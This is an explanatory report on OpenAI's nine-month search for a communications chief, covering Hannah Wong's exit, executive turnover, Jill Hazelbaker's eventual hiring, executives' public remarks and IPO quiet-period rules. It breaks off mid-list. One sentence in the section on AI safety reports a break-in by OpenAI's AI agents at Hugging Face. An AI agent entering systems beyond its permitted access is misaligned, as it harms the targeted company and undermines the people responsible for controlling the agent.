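# OpenAI's search for a chief communications officer, December 2025 to November 2026

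## What OpenAI's communications chief did until January 2026

By late September 2026, OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had been looking for a new chief communications officer for nine months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s search for a chief communications officer hits 9 months*, Fortune). Its first choice, Jill Hazelbaker of the ride-hailing company Uber, had declined the job in the spring. On 3 November, OpenAI announced that she would join after all, in the broader role of chief corporate affairs officer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*).

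OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco, with about 4,500 employees. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded it in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its main business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It develops large language models, which generate text and computer code on request, and sells access to them through ChatGPT and business tools. Altman has been chief executive since 2019, apart from a few days in November 2023, and Brockman is president. In June 2026 the company confidentially filed the paperwork for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). In November Brockman told a technology conference in California that OpenAI expected to be ready for the IPO in 2027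 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

### The duties of the post

A chief communications officer (CCO) oversees what a company tells the press, the public and its staff. OpenAI had no one with that title until August 2024, when it promoted Hannah Wong, who already worked on its communications. Axios' *OpenAI names Hannah Wong as chief communications officer* listed the job's responsibilities as media relations, internal communications, strategic messaging, events, brand design, social media, and community and talent partnerships.

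Media relations means answering reporters, arranging interviews and deciding which executive gives them. Strategic messaging means choosing the few points a company wants every spokesperson to make, and the words for them. Internal communications covers what management tells employees. At a company as closely watched as OpenAI, a note to staff can reach the public within hours, so it is in effect written for the press as well.

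The list does not include lobbying, dealings with investors, or decisions about which models OpenAI releases, which customers it accepts or how it tests its systems. A CCO may advise on those decisions, but other executives make them.

How much that advice counts depends partly on whom the executive reports to. Wong reported to Altman, as she had before her promotion, so she had direct access to the person who made, or at least approved, the decisions she would later have to explain.

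### Hannah Wong's tenure

Wong came to OpenAI from Apple in 2021, when OpenAI was still a small research laboratory. The communications team had eight members when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, its first widely known product, in November 2022. By August 2024 the team had more than 50, across the United States, Europe and Asia.

Wong told Axios that the team looked for generalists who also had deep expertise in a particular field. Axios' *OpenAI expands its communications operation* named three recruits: Liz Bourgeois for policy, Lindsay McCallum for products and research, and Steve Sharpe for partnerships. Bourgeois had worked for the US Treasury and Meta, and was the first member of the team based in Washington. Axios cited regulatory and legal pressure and public scepticism as background to the hiring.

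By the time of Wong's promotion, about 100 million people used ChatGPT every week. Lindsey Held, then OpenAI's head of public relations, told Axios that people often treated the company and its executives as spokespeople for the whole AI industry. Because the audience was so wide, Wong used "broad, simple language" whoever the company was trying to reach. The team also gave ChatGPT its drafts with instructions such as "poke holes in this argument", or asked it to criticise a statement from a particular audience's point of view.

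### The removal of Sam Altman, November 2023

Wong faced the hardest test of her tenure before she became chief communications officer. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive. In a blog post, the board gave one reason, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Fortune (2023) called the insinuation vague. In the same post, the board removed Brockman as chairman but said he would keep his job. Brockman resigned within hours in a note to employees, which he also posted on X.

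Hardly anyone had warning of Altman's removal. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, learned of it only a minute before the public did, a person familiar with the situation told Axios (*How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president*, 2023). By the next day Brockman, whom the board had demoted, had published a more detailed account than the board's, and Altman had reposted it.

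A statement sent to employees over the weekend ruled out "malfeasance" and attributed the removal to a "breakdown in communications between Sam Altman and the board", Fortune (2023) reported. The statement was hardly more specific than the blog post and did not calm employees, more than nine in ten of whom threatened to leave. Five days after removing Altman, OpenAI agreed to take him back. *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (Metz, 2023) is dated 29 November, the day he formally resumed the post.

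Communications professionals treated the handling of Altman's firing as an example of what to avoid. Ragan's trade article *Executive communications lessons from OpenAI’s firing of Sam Altman* argued that the lack of information fed speculation. Altman had represented OpenAI at public events earlier that week, which made the decision look last-minute. Ragan also argued that the poorly handled announcement cast doubt on the board's ability to manage the business.

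Wong's part is harder to establish. eWEEK's *OpenAI Communications Chief Exits* (2025) called her "instrumental" in managing the crisis but did not describe anything she did. The board, the remaining managers, and Altman and Brockman from outside were all speaking at once during those five days. Altman also had his own advisers, including Chris Lehane, a communications consultant who encouraged him to use social media and later joined OpenAI. One adjective in a trade publication is not enough evidence to credit Wong with Altman's return or to blame her for the board's announcement. The episode does show that an experienced head of communications could not get OpenAI to present a single public position while its directors and managers were at odds.

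### Wong's departure

Wong announced in mid-December 2025 that she would leave at the end of January. She wrote on LinkedIn that after nearly five years and "a lot of reflection" it was time to "step back and move into my next chapter". She added that there was never a good time to leave a place she cared about, but ChatGPT had just turned three, the plans for 2026 were strong, and "this feels like the right time". She planned to take a break and spend time with her family before choosing her next job. TechRadar's *OpenAI's communication chief steps down* took her wording as a sign that the decision was hers rather than the company's.

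Altman and Fidji Simo, then head of OpenAI's applications business, said in a joint statement that Wong had played "a defining role in shaping how people understand OpenAI". The statement appeared in Axios' *OpenAI comms chief Hannah Wong to depart the company*, which also reported that a deputy would lead the team while OpenAI held a formal search for a successor. Neither Axios nor TechRadar reported a quarrel or other hidden reason for her exit.

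Wong was promoted to CCO in August 2024 and held the title for about a year and a half, as TechRadar correctly reported. eWEEK wrote that Wong had been CCO for only four months, which could suggest a problem with the post. It also wrote that other OpenAI leaders who left in 2024 had left in 2025, so it seems to have dated the events of summer 2024 a year late. Both errors affect how Wong's departure looks.

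The other error concerns the length of the vacancy. Forlini dated Wong's LinkedIn post to January 2026, although eWEEK had quoted it on 16 December. Forlini's figure of nine months fits the search, counted from the December announcement. The job had been vacant for a little under eight months when the article appeared, because Wong stayed until the end of January. The difference is small, but OpenAI had those extra weeks to look for a successor while Wong was still at work.

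### Why the post bears on AI safety

A company that develops AI models tests them on its own computers, judges whether the results are good enough, and decides when to release them. If a test goes wrong, its staff may be the only people who know. Outsiders find out when the company chooses to disclose the problem, or when a law, court or contract requires it to. Otherwise, they depend on an employee talking or a victim noticing the damage. The people who write the company's public statements therefore have some influence over how much regulators, customers and other researchers know about the risks.

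Held told Axios that OpenAI aimed to be "really transparent in our communications and forthright about our safety work". Critics have since complained that the company is not transparent enough, as Forlini noted when reporting Hazelbaker's appointment.

Altman's removal shows how much can stay hidden from the public. The statement to employees in November 2023 said that the decision had nothing to do with OpenAI's safety practices. In May 2024 Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove him, gave a much fuller explanation in an interview. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had given it an inaccurate picture of the company's few formal safety processes. Fortune (2024) reported her saying that the four directors had concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". OpenAI did not answer the magazine's request for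 comment. Two months before the interview, an outside law firm's inquiry had found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but no written report followed, so the public could not weigh its findings against Toner's account.

The two explanations could both be true. Toner complained about Altman's honesty, and a director can distrust an executive's account of the safety processes without objecting to the processes themselves. But the 2023 statement gave no indication that safety was involved, and six months passed before a director said publicly that it was.

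Altman has since taken some of the blame for public misunderstanding of OpenAI's approach to safety. In *OpenAI is facing a communications challenge*, Umoh quotes him as saying that if people misunderstand it, "that means we've done a bad job of communicating". But people may also understand the approach and object to it, in which case better wording will not help.

The same distinction matters for the vacancy. Forlini set the empty post beside a list of OpenAI's troubles in 2026: an agreement with the Pentagon, a court case against Elon Musk, a break-in by its AI agents at the company Hugging Face, and a lawsuit by Apple. That these things happened while OpenAI had no permanent CCO is no evidence that the vacancy caused them. The crisis of 2023, after all, came while Wong was running communications. A fair comparison has to look at how OpenAI explained itself in each dispute, and four questions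 serve for all of them:

1. Who spoke first, and how soon? A company that breaks the news itself can choose the facts and the words. If a reporter, a victim or an opponent in court gets there before it, the company has to answer someone else's version.
2. What did OpenAI later correct? New facts may come to light after an honest first statement, so a correction is not in itself a mark against the company. What counts is whether OpenAI could have known better at the time, and whether it made the correction unprompted.
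3. Who controlled what OpenAI could say? Judges, government customers and securities law can all limit a company's statements, and no communications chief can lift those limits.
4. Did the trouble lie in the decision or in its explanation? In 2023 it probably lay in both. The board explained itself badly, but nearly the whole staff opposed what it had done, and a better blog post might not have kept them. A CCO can repair a poor explanation, whereas a poor decision is within reach only if the CCO hears of it in time and the chief executive is willing to listen.

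## The search, from Wong's departure to Hazelbaker's appointment

### Kate Rouch's search, December to April

eWEEK reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had put Kate Rouch, its chief marketing officer, in charge of finding Wong's successor. Lindsey Held Bolton, a vice president of communications and former head of public relations, would lead the communications team in the meantime. According to Axios, she would report to Rouch.

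Wong had reported to Altman when she became CCO, but her interim replacement would report to the head of marketing. This put communications further from the chief executive before OpenAI had found a candidate for the permanent job. The arrangement was temporary, but in September 2026 OpenAI was still considering whether the permanent communications chief should also work under marketing.

Rouch stayed for about two months after Wong left. In early April she wrote on LinkedIn that she was "stepping down" to focus on her recovery from cancer. Gary Briggs, a former chief marketing officer of Meta, filled in for her, as he had during an earlier leave. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported that Briggs would also recruit the next permanent marketing chief. But The Verge's *OpenAI’s AGI boss is taking a leave of absence*, citing an internal memo, reported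 that Briggs would report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and that both men would work with Rouch to find a new marketing chief. She hoped to return in a narrower role.

Neither outlet named anyone to take over the search for a communications chief. Rouch, who had been responsible for it, may have continued, since she was also helping to choose her own successor, or she may have handed it to Briggs, Kwon or the company's recruiters. OpenAI now had two senior posts to fill, the communications job and the one Rouch had just left.

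Fidji Simo, by then chief executive of AGI deployment, had written the memo to explain that she was taking several weeks of medical leave after a relapse of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic condition. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Brockman took charge of OpenAI's products while she was away. Kwon, the chief financial officer Sarah Friar and the chief revenue officer Denise Dresser divided the business side among themselves. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, moved to special projects, including a possible joint venture with private equity firms, and reported directly to Altman.

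Simo's leave also affected communications. Kerry Flynn, a media reporter at Axios, noted that Simo had been a prominent voice in OpenAI's announcements to staff and the public. In March, Simo had told employees that the company would no longer let "side quests" distract it from its core business. On 2 April, the day before the news of her leave, she had announced that OpenAI was buying TBPN, an online talk show. OpenAI now also had no permanent head of communications or marketing. Its spokesperson Elana Widmann told The Verge that the company had "a strong leadership team" and could carry on "with continuity and momentum".

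### Who led the team in the meantime

Reports differ on who ran communications after Wong left. In December 2025, Axios and eWEEK named Held Bolton. In November 2026, Forlini wrote that Chris Lehane had led the team since Wong's departure. Lehane advised Altman as a consultant during the crisis of November 2023 and now leads OpenAI's global affairs work. Two days after Forlini's article, *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’: Jill Hazelbaker joins OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) also named Lehane, but much of its account of the vacancy came from Fortune, so it adds little independent support.

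Axios and eWEEK were describing a plan, while Forlini was looking back over ten months. Held Bolton may have started as interim lead and later been replaced by Lehane, which Forlini's account would have simplified. Or she may have managed the team day to day while Lehane had overall responsibility. If there was a handover, its date is not public. Rouch's departure in April would have been an obvious time for one, because it left Held Bolton without the boss OpenAI had given her, but neither Axios nor The Verge mentioned a new communications lead when they reported the changes.

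If Held Bolton was still in charge of the team after April, and still under marketing, she reported to Briggs, who reported to Kwon, so there were at least two managers between her and Altman. If Lehane was in charge, the team had a more senior leader, but he was also responsible for the company's global affairs. It is therefore uncertain whose advice on public statements Altman was getting during the disputes of early 2026, and how many people it passed through.

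### The candidates

OpenAI spoke to several experienced communications executives. People with knowledge of the search told The Information that the executives included Jill Hazelbaker of Uber; Sarah O'Brien, who runs communications for Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design; and Aaron Zamost, who had worked in communications at the payments company Square. Some candidates had told OpenAI that the job was inherently hard because Altman and other executives speak so freely in public.

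The Information's article dates from between mid-May and early July, since it gives Hazelbaker a title she received on 11 May. It reported that OpenAI had talked to candidates but had not chosen one. Forlini later reported that OpenAI had chosen Hazelbaker, but that she had turned the job down in the spring. The Information's sources may have known about the talks but not the offer, or they may have spoken before OpenAI made it. Forlini's account is later and more specific, and it fits OpenAI's next step, bringing in outside recruiters. Neither outlet reported an offer to O'Brien or Zamost.

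Hazelbaker started out in politics, as communications director for John McCain's presidential campaign in 2007 and 2008 and press secretary for Michael Bloomberg's 2009 re-election campaign as mayor of New York. These dates come from Uber's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to investors that US law requires when a listed company changes its senior management. She joined Google in January 2010. Uber's official biography, *Jill Hazelbaker*, lists her roles there as head of corporate communications, then head of communications for Europe, the Middle East and Africa and of government relations in Europe. After a year in charge of communications and public policy at Snap, Snapchat's owner, she moved to Uber in October 2015.

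Hazelbaker started at Uber as deputy to Rachel Whetstone, the head of policy and communications, and succeeded her in April 2017 (Fortune, 2017), while co-founder Travis Kalanick was still chief executive. She stayed on under his successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, and was running communications when Uber went public in May 2019. She took on marketing as well the following month. This experience made her an obvious person to approach for a company preparing to go public while under political pressure.

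Hazelbaker had been at Uber for 11 years when OpenAI announced her appointment, but by the filing's dates, she had been its president and chief corporate affairs officer for less than six months. Forlini wrote that she had held that title for 11 years.

### The offer Hazelbaker declined

On 11 May Uber made Hazelbaker president and chief corporate affairs officer, one of two presidents at the company (Axios, *Uber now has 2 presidents to lead platform expansion*, 2026). She kept her existing work and took over the safety operations teams, as well as human resources from Nikki Krishnamurthy, who was stepping down. The promotion came with $1.25 million in stock options and $3.75 million in restricted stock units, shares that she would receive only if she stayed long enough and met performance conditions.

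Forlini dated OpenAI's offer only to "the spring", so it is unclear whether the offer came before or after the promotion. If it came before, Uber may have promoted Hazelbaker partly to keep her, or she may have refused the offer because she knew the promotion was coming. If it came after, she had just accepted new duties and a large share award. No source connects the two events, and Uber may have had other reasons to promote her. But the promotion gave her a strong reason to stay, and it is better documented than the reasons Forlini's sources suggested.

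Forlini wrote that those sources suspected Hazelbaker had said no because of her close relationship with Khosrowshahi, her wish to be on the East Coast for her family, and her already high salary. Forlini attributed none of these reasons to Hazelbaker herself.

The East Coast is the most convincing reason, because OpenAI eventually agreed that she could live there. But nobody has reported what the company proposed in the spring, and it may have offered the same arrangement then.

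Loyalty to Khosrowshahi may also have made her decision harder, but it cannot explain why her answer changed, since she presumably knew him just as well in November, when she agreed to leave. They had worked together for almost nine years, and in the filing he called her "a proven leader who translates priorities into results".

Hazelbaker's award in May made leaving Uber more expensive, since executives who resign usually lose shares they have not yet earned. By November OpenAI may have raised its offer enough to make up for that, or money may have mattered less to her than the sources thought. Forlini wrote that OpenAI seemed to have made her "an offer she cannot refuse", but gave no figure.

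Changes in OpenAI's management that spring may also have made the job less attractive, although Forlini's sources did not mention them. Rouch had stepped down, Simo was on leave, and other executives had divided their work. Anyone who joined in April or May could not have been sure who would be in charge by the autumn. At Uber, Hazelbaker had a promotion and worked for a chief executive she knew.

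Three weeks after her promotion, Uber announced that it was cutting 23% of the jobs in its People and Places division, which covers human resources, recruitment, workplaces and company culture. The Next Web's *Uber cuts nearly a quarter of its HR division* described the cuts as an early move by the new president. They affected less than 1% of Uber's 34,000 corporate employees.

### The departures of the summer

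OpenAI's own recruiters had trouble filling the post, and over the summer the company hired Daversa Partners, an executive search firm. Umoh reported this in *OpenAI is facing a communications challenge—without a communications chief*, restating Forlini's findings from a few days earlier. By the time Daversa began work, many of the people a new communications chief would have worked with were leaving.

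On 17 April Kevin Weil, a former chief product officer who had moved to OpenAI's science project, and Bill Peebles, who had led its video generator Sora, said they were leaving, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). In July Simo, whose leave was supposed to last several weeks, gave up her executive role and became an adviser. Lightcap announced his departure in August, four months after he stopped being chief operating officer. Dresser left the same month, less than a year after joining, and OpenAI replaced her with Dali Rajic, the president of the cybersecurity company Wiz.

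The turnover extended to safety leaders, whose work a communications chief would have to explain. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that one executive would oversee both research and safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also listed the exits of Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics.

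Brockman gained the most from Simo's exit. Two-thirds of the organisation had reported up to her when she worked full-time. Hinchliffe (2026) wrote in *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives* that Brockman took over many of her responsibilities, while Kwon and Friar took others. A source told Axios that he was "a founder in founder mode", meeting more customers and more of the company's teams than ever. After spending the previous year mainly on computing power and building models, he was assembling a leadership team that he hoped would overtake the rival Anthropic in sales to businesses.

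Axios presented the changes as strategic, and a second source called them a long-overdue removal of underperforming executives. Underperformance may explain some of the departures, but Simo and Rouch left their posts because they were ill, and Dresser's stated reason was that she wanted to pursue other opportunities. Both of Axios' sources were anonymous, and Axios did not say whether either had a part in the changes.

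Chris Malone, who was in charge of building data centres, left too in late August. He had joined only in March. Asked about the departures on CNBC, Brockman said he did not think they were very unusual, 정 (2026) reported in *IPO 앞둔 오픈AI, 핵심 인력 잇단 이탈…데이터센터 총괄도 떠나* for the South Korean site iNews24. Brockman said OpenAI attracted so much attention that people examined its departures more closely than those at other companies.

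Brockman had a point about the attention. Few companies see their data-centre managers' resignations reported in the *Wall Street Journal*, as Malone's was. But the attention does not explain how many people left. Of four senior executives Hinchliffe named from OpenAI's hiring of the previous two years (Simo, Friar, Rouch and Dresser), only Friar still had her original job. None of these reports compared OpenAI's turnover with that of similar companies, so Brockman could be right that it was ordinary for a business growing so fast. The turnover would still have worried a candidate who wanted to know who her colleagues would be in a year.

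Reporting lines at the company could also change quickly. In his few months there, Malone first reported directly to Brockman and then, after a reorganisation, to a vice president, Sachin Katti.

### A job without a settled rank

In late September OpenAI had still not decided how senior its communications chief should be. One option was for the CCO to report to Brockman. Another, Umoh wrote, was to report to the chief marketing officer, but that job had been vacant since April. OpenAI had hired the global marketing chief of the software company ServiceNow by June, according to *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026), but evidently not as chief marketing officer, since Umoh still described that post as empty three months later.

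The choice of reporting line also affected who would want the job. A CCO under Brockman would work for the man who now ran much of the business, while one under marketing would report to someone OpenAI had not yet chosen, who might want a different head of communications. Experienced candidates could fairly ask OpenAI to settle the question first. The company may have left it open deliberately so it could offer more to a strong candidate, but that would have made the job harder to describe to everyone else.

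OpenAI told Fortune that it was focused on finding the right person and did not want to rush. That may have been true, but it left out that OpenAI had offered Hazelbaker the job months earlier and would have filled it by the summer if she had accepted. Her refusal caused at least part of the delay, and the company had since hired a search firm to help.

### Hazelbaker's appointment

On 3 November OpenAI announced that Hazelbaker would join after all as chief corporate affairs officer. She would report to Brockman, start in early December, and stay on the East Coast but spend some of her time in San Francisco. Brockman said in the announcement that how OpenAI communicates and earns public trust had "never been more important". Hsiao (2026) described her task in *OpenAI taps former Uber executive Jill Hazelbaker to lead corporate affairs* as shaping how OpenAI deals with the public and with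 the institutions that influence AI's future.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the role was new and broader than a typical communications chief's. Constantin listed communications, social media and partnerships among its duties. Hazelbaker will also look after OpenAI's reputation and corporate brand, and try to raise public trust.

The title is new at OpenAI, but the duties are less so. Wong's job already included social media, brand design and some partnerships. Hazelbaker's responsibility for the brand and for partnerships sounds broader, and the list of her duties also names reputation and public trust. But a communications chief normally works on a company's reputation whether or not the job description mentions it. Forlini wrote simply that Hazelbaker was replacing Wong. The job seems best described as an enlarged version of Wong's, though outsiders can't tell how much larger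 it is until OpenAI says which teams will report to Hazelbaker.

The job is also narrower than the one she was leaving, so broader responsibilities probably weren't what changed her mind. At Uber she was in charge of communications, marketing, public policy, safety operations, human resources, recruiting and real estate. Her listed duties at OpenAI don't include public policy, or any marketing beyond the corporate brand. She was also giving up the title of president.

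In one respect Hazelbaker's position is weaker than Wong's was in 2024, because she will report to the president and Wong reported to the chief executive. But Brockman, the president, oversaw far more of the company in November 2026 than when Wong became CCO, and he can involve Hazelbaker in his own decisions. The appointment also gave the job the higher of the two ranks that had been in question in September, so Hazelbaker will know who her boss is without waiting for OpenAI to choose a marketing chief.

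It is unconfirmed whether she had started work by 5 December. Exa's *uber Executives*, an automatically compiled company directory and so a weak source, gives 30 November as the date she was due to leave Uber, which would fit a start in early December.

### How long the post was vacant

Fortune reported in September that the search had lasted nine months, and in November that the post had been vacant for ten months. Both figures depend on whether the count starts from Wong's announcement or her last day.

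| Counted from | To Fortune's report, 23 September | To the appointment, 3 November | To the planned start, early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong's announcement, 15 December 2025 | just over 9 months | about 10½ months | about 11½ months |
| Wong's departure, end of January 2026 | a little under 8 months | just over 9 months | about 10 months |

The search had lasted nine months by September, and nine months also passed between Wong's last day and the announcement that Hazelbaker would succeed her. Umoh wrote in September that the post had been vacant for nine months, although her next paragraph said that Wong had stepped down in January. The Information put Wong's exit in December, which would make the search and the vacancy equally long, but it probably mistook the date she announced her departure for the date she left. Fortune's November figure of ten months is right only if the count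 starts in early January or includes the weeks before Hazelbaker's planned first day. The gap between Wong's last day and Hazelbaker's planned first day was about ten months.

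## What OpenAI's executives say in public

The candidates who thought the communications job was inherently hard complained that OpenAI's executives have "a long leash" in public. They said Altman in particular makes many appearances and seems to set his own agenda. The Information published *OpenAI's PR Challenge* in May 2026, and a copy stored on May 28 shows its headline.

The Information heard the complaint from unnamed people who had spoken to the candidates, so it is at best second-hand. Candidates also have a reason to stress a job's difficulty, because it helps them ask for more money or authority. The reporter, Stephanie Palazzolo, suggested the difficulty of managing such executives might help explain why the post was empty.

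Altman appears often. In the first half of September 2026, he spoke at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow its most advanced work, and gave Fortune a filmed interview. The extent of his communications staff's involvement is not public. But a communications chief would probably worry less about how often executives appear than about having to repair what they say.

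### Sarah Friar and the "backstop"

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, explained at a Wall Street Journal conference how the company hoped to pay for its chips. She wanted support from "an ecosystem of banks, private equity, maybe even governmental", and spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". A backstop here is a government promise to cover a loan if the borrower cannot. When the interviewer, Sarah Krouse, asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar replied, "Exactly."

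After Friar described a guarantee that OpenAI would welcome, Krouse asked whether the company was discussing the idea with the White House. According to the transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025), Friar replied that the White House often asked for OpenAI's view of the industry, but that she had "nothing to announce".

Many listeners took the remark as a request for a bailout like the one the banks had received. Friar withdrew it on LinkedIn the same day, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" and that OpenAI was not seeking one for its infrastructure. Altman followed with two long posts. By 7 November, US officials speaking anonymously had ruled out a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

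PR Daily's *OpenAI scurries to walk back CFO’s ‘backstop’ snafu* attributed the affair to "one wrong word". Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, argued that the comparison with the banks was mistaken because no technology company is too big to fail. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government backstop* was more critical and described the original comments as "quite explicit" in context.

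Tom's Hardware has the better case on the wording. Friar brought up the backstop herself, explained it as a guarantee, and confirmed it when Krouse gave her a chance to take it back. That doesn't prove OpenAI had a policy of seeking guarantees, since she may have been thinking aloud. But outsiders could not tell whether she had misstated what the company wanted or had stated it accurately and then regretted it.

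Hannah Wong was still chief communications officer at the time, so having someone in the post does not prevent this kind of slip. Friar posted the quick correction under her own name, and it is not known whether Wong helped with it.

### Altman and the timing of the IPO

OpenAI announced its confidential IPO filing on 8 June 2026. The company wrote in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." An S-1 is the registration statement a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. OpenAI added that it had not chosen a date and that the sale might be "a while" off, because some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company.

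The announcement followed an approach Lindsey Held Bolton described in Axios' *The PR team tasked with demystifying generative AI* (2024). She said leaks were bound to happen at a fast-growing company, so her team often published what it told employees, with more context than a leak would provide. In June 2026 OpenAI released the news before reporters did, but it also invited questions about when it would go public.

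Altman answered them on 11 September, in an interview with Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, at OpenAI's headquarters. He said that, given what was happening with safety, "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public". Asked whether that ruled out 2026, he replied, "I would say not 2026." *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that Altman wanted time to work out what safety would require and how companies and governments could cooperate. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reported that he was happy to do that "as a private company".

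On the Tuesday before Fortune released the interview, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused both companies of developing AI irresponsibly. On Saturday, the day the interview came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI. Berkowitz and Phifer thought Altman's remark put pressure on Amodei, because investors had expected Anthropic to go public that year too.

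Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, accepted that the safety fears were valid but wondered whether executives found it easier to discuss a future catastrophe than present problems. She noted that investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and were still waiting for a return.

The timing gives her doubts some support, because the idea of a delay came before Altman's reason for it. As Ma recalled, the New York Times reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. A main consideration then was the IPO of Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose shares rose at first and then fell sharply. OpenAI's June announcement gave a reason for waiting but did not mention safety. Still, the company may have had more than one reason, and concern about AI safety grew a great deal over the summer. Safety work could also have been among the things that OpenAI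 thought would be easier to do as a private company.

OpenAI has not corrected Altman's statement, and Brockman's forecast in November that the company would be ready in 2027 agrees with it. Altman made the statement in a prepared interview on OpenAI's own premises, so it is weak evidence that he speaks without a plan. He was less careful when asked whether the heads of the leading AI companies would meet to discuss safety. He said he would not "pre-announce private discussions", but then said he thought "that will happen".

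### The case for frank executives

Executives who can speak without waiting for approval can make mistakes, as Friar did, but they can also correct them quickly. She withdrew her remark within hours. If lawyers and colleagues had needed to approve the correction, it might have taken another day, while other people decided what she had meant.

People may also find a named executive who answers questions more believable than an unsigned statement. In November 2023, OpenAI's board explained its firing of Altman in a vague blog post, and Brockman soon posted a more detailed, competing account on X. Altman can also reach a large audience on X, without a reporter choosing which of his words to print.

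Outsiders also benefit when executives speak freely. In the September interview Altman said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". A cautious adviser might have cut that, since future shareholders will read it, but it gives the public a standard to judge him by. And if Friar's first answer was accurate, people learned more about OpenAI's hopes for government help from that answer than from the correction. Tighter control over what executives say might spare OpenAI some embarrassment, but it would leave regulators and researchers with fewer clues to what the company's leaders think.

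A communications chief could accept all this and still prepare executives better. An interviewer asking a finance chief about chips was likely to ask who would pay for them, so Friar could have rehearsed her answer.

### The public's view of AI

Americans have become warier of AI. In August 2026 a Pew Research Center survey found that 8% of Americans were more excited than concerned about it, down from 18% in 2021. Umoh, who reported the figures, did not give the sample size or the wording of the question. The other 92% may include people who are about equally excited and concerned, so they are not necessarily all opponents of AI. The fall took five years, and Wong worked at OpenAI for most of them, so the vacancy cannot explain it.

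Altman at least partly blames poor explanation, saying that the AI industry has done a "terrible job" of explaining the technology's benefits to ordinary people. He has also said that if people misunderstand OpenAI's approach to safety, the company has communicated badly.

But many people may understand AI well enough and dislike it. Forlini reported growing concern about harm to society, jobs and the environment, and named the backlash against data centres as a key issue in the November midterm elections. Someone who objects to a data centre near home, or expects AI to take over their work, may have the facts right. Coxon, who also objected, had worked inside both companies and knew more about AI development than most of the public.

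Using the technology has not made Americans more enthusiastic either. Many millions of people have taken up ChatGPT, which did not exist in 2021, yet excitement in the United States has fallen since then. This is not conclusive, because people can use a chatbot every day and know little about how its maker tests it, but it does suggest that Altman's diagnosis is incomplete. Telling people about benefits they have missed will do little about the drawbacks they have already noticed.

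### OpenAI's efforts to win support

OpenAI enlarged its policy staff in 2026. In June it announced that Dean Ball, who had helped write President Trump's AI Action Plan, would join on 6 July to run a new team, Strategic Futures. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* that the team would study the risks of the most advanced AI, its effects on jobs, and relations between AI companies, governments and society. Ball would report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer.

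In September, OpenAI hired three more people to work with state governments. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, named them as Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official, for the Northeast; Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who had worked for Meta, for the Southeast; and Thomas MacLellan for cyber defence. They joined the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, who favours what he calls "reverse federalism", in which OpenAI encourages large states to pass similar AI laws that then serve as a national standard if Congress doesn't set one.

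Curi credited OpenAI with influencing the AI transparency laws of California and New York, which help determine what AI companies have to disclose. If Forlini is right that Lehane was also running communications, he was trying to shape the rules on disclosure while overseeing what OpenAI disclosed voluntarily, which gave one person a lot of influence over public information. Many companies combine lobbying and communications, and the overlap is no sign of wrongdoing.

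All four of these hires deal mainly with officials. OpenAI bought the talk show TBPN in April to reach a wider audience, or at least people who follow the technology business. Owning the show lets OpenAI's executives speak at length without an outside editor. But the company most needs to be believed about itself, and viewers who know that it pays the hosts may trust them less on that subject.

### The quiet period

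OpenAI's executives will have to be more careful as the IPO approaches. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors are supposed to judge new shares by a prospectus, which sets out the company's finances and risks, and not by publicity. A company must watch what it says during the "quiet period" around the filing of its registration statement, and lawyers call a breach "gun-jumping".

The main restriction is on making an "offer" of shares at the wrong time or in the wrong form. According to *Quiet Period*, the SEC's guide for investors, the SEC and the courts read that word broadly enough to include statements that might arouse public interest in the company or its shares. A forecast that the industry will grow can count, as the law firm Gibson Dunn warns in *Communications During the IPO Process* (2025). Its guide sets out the following stages:

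1. Until 30 days before the public filing, a company can say most things under a protection called Rule 163A, provided it does not mention the IPO. It must also take reasonable steps to stop anyone from publishing or spreading the statement during those last 30 days.
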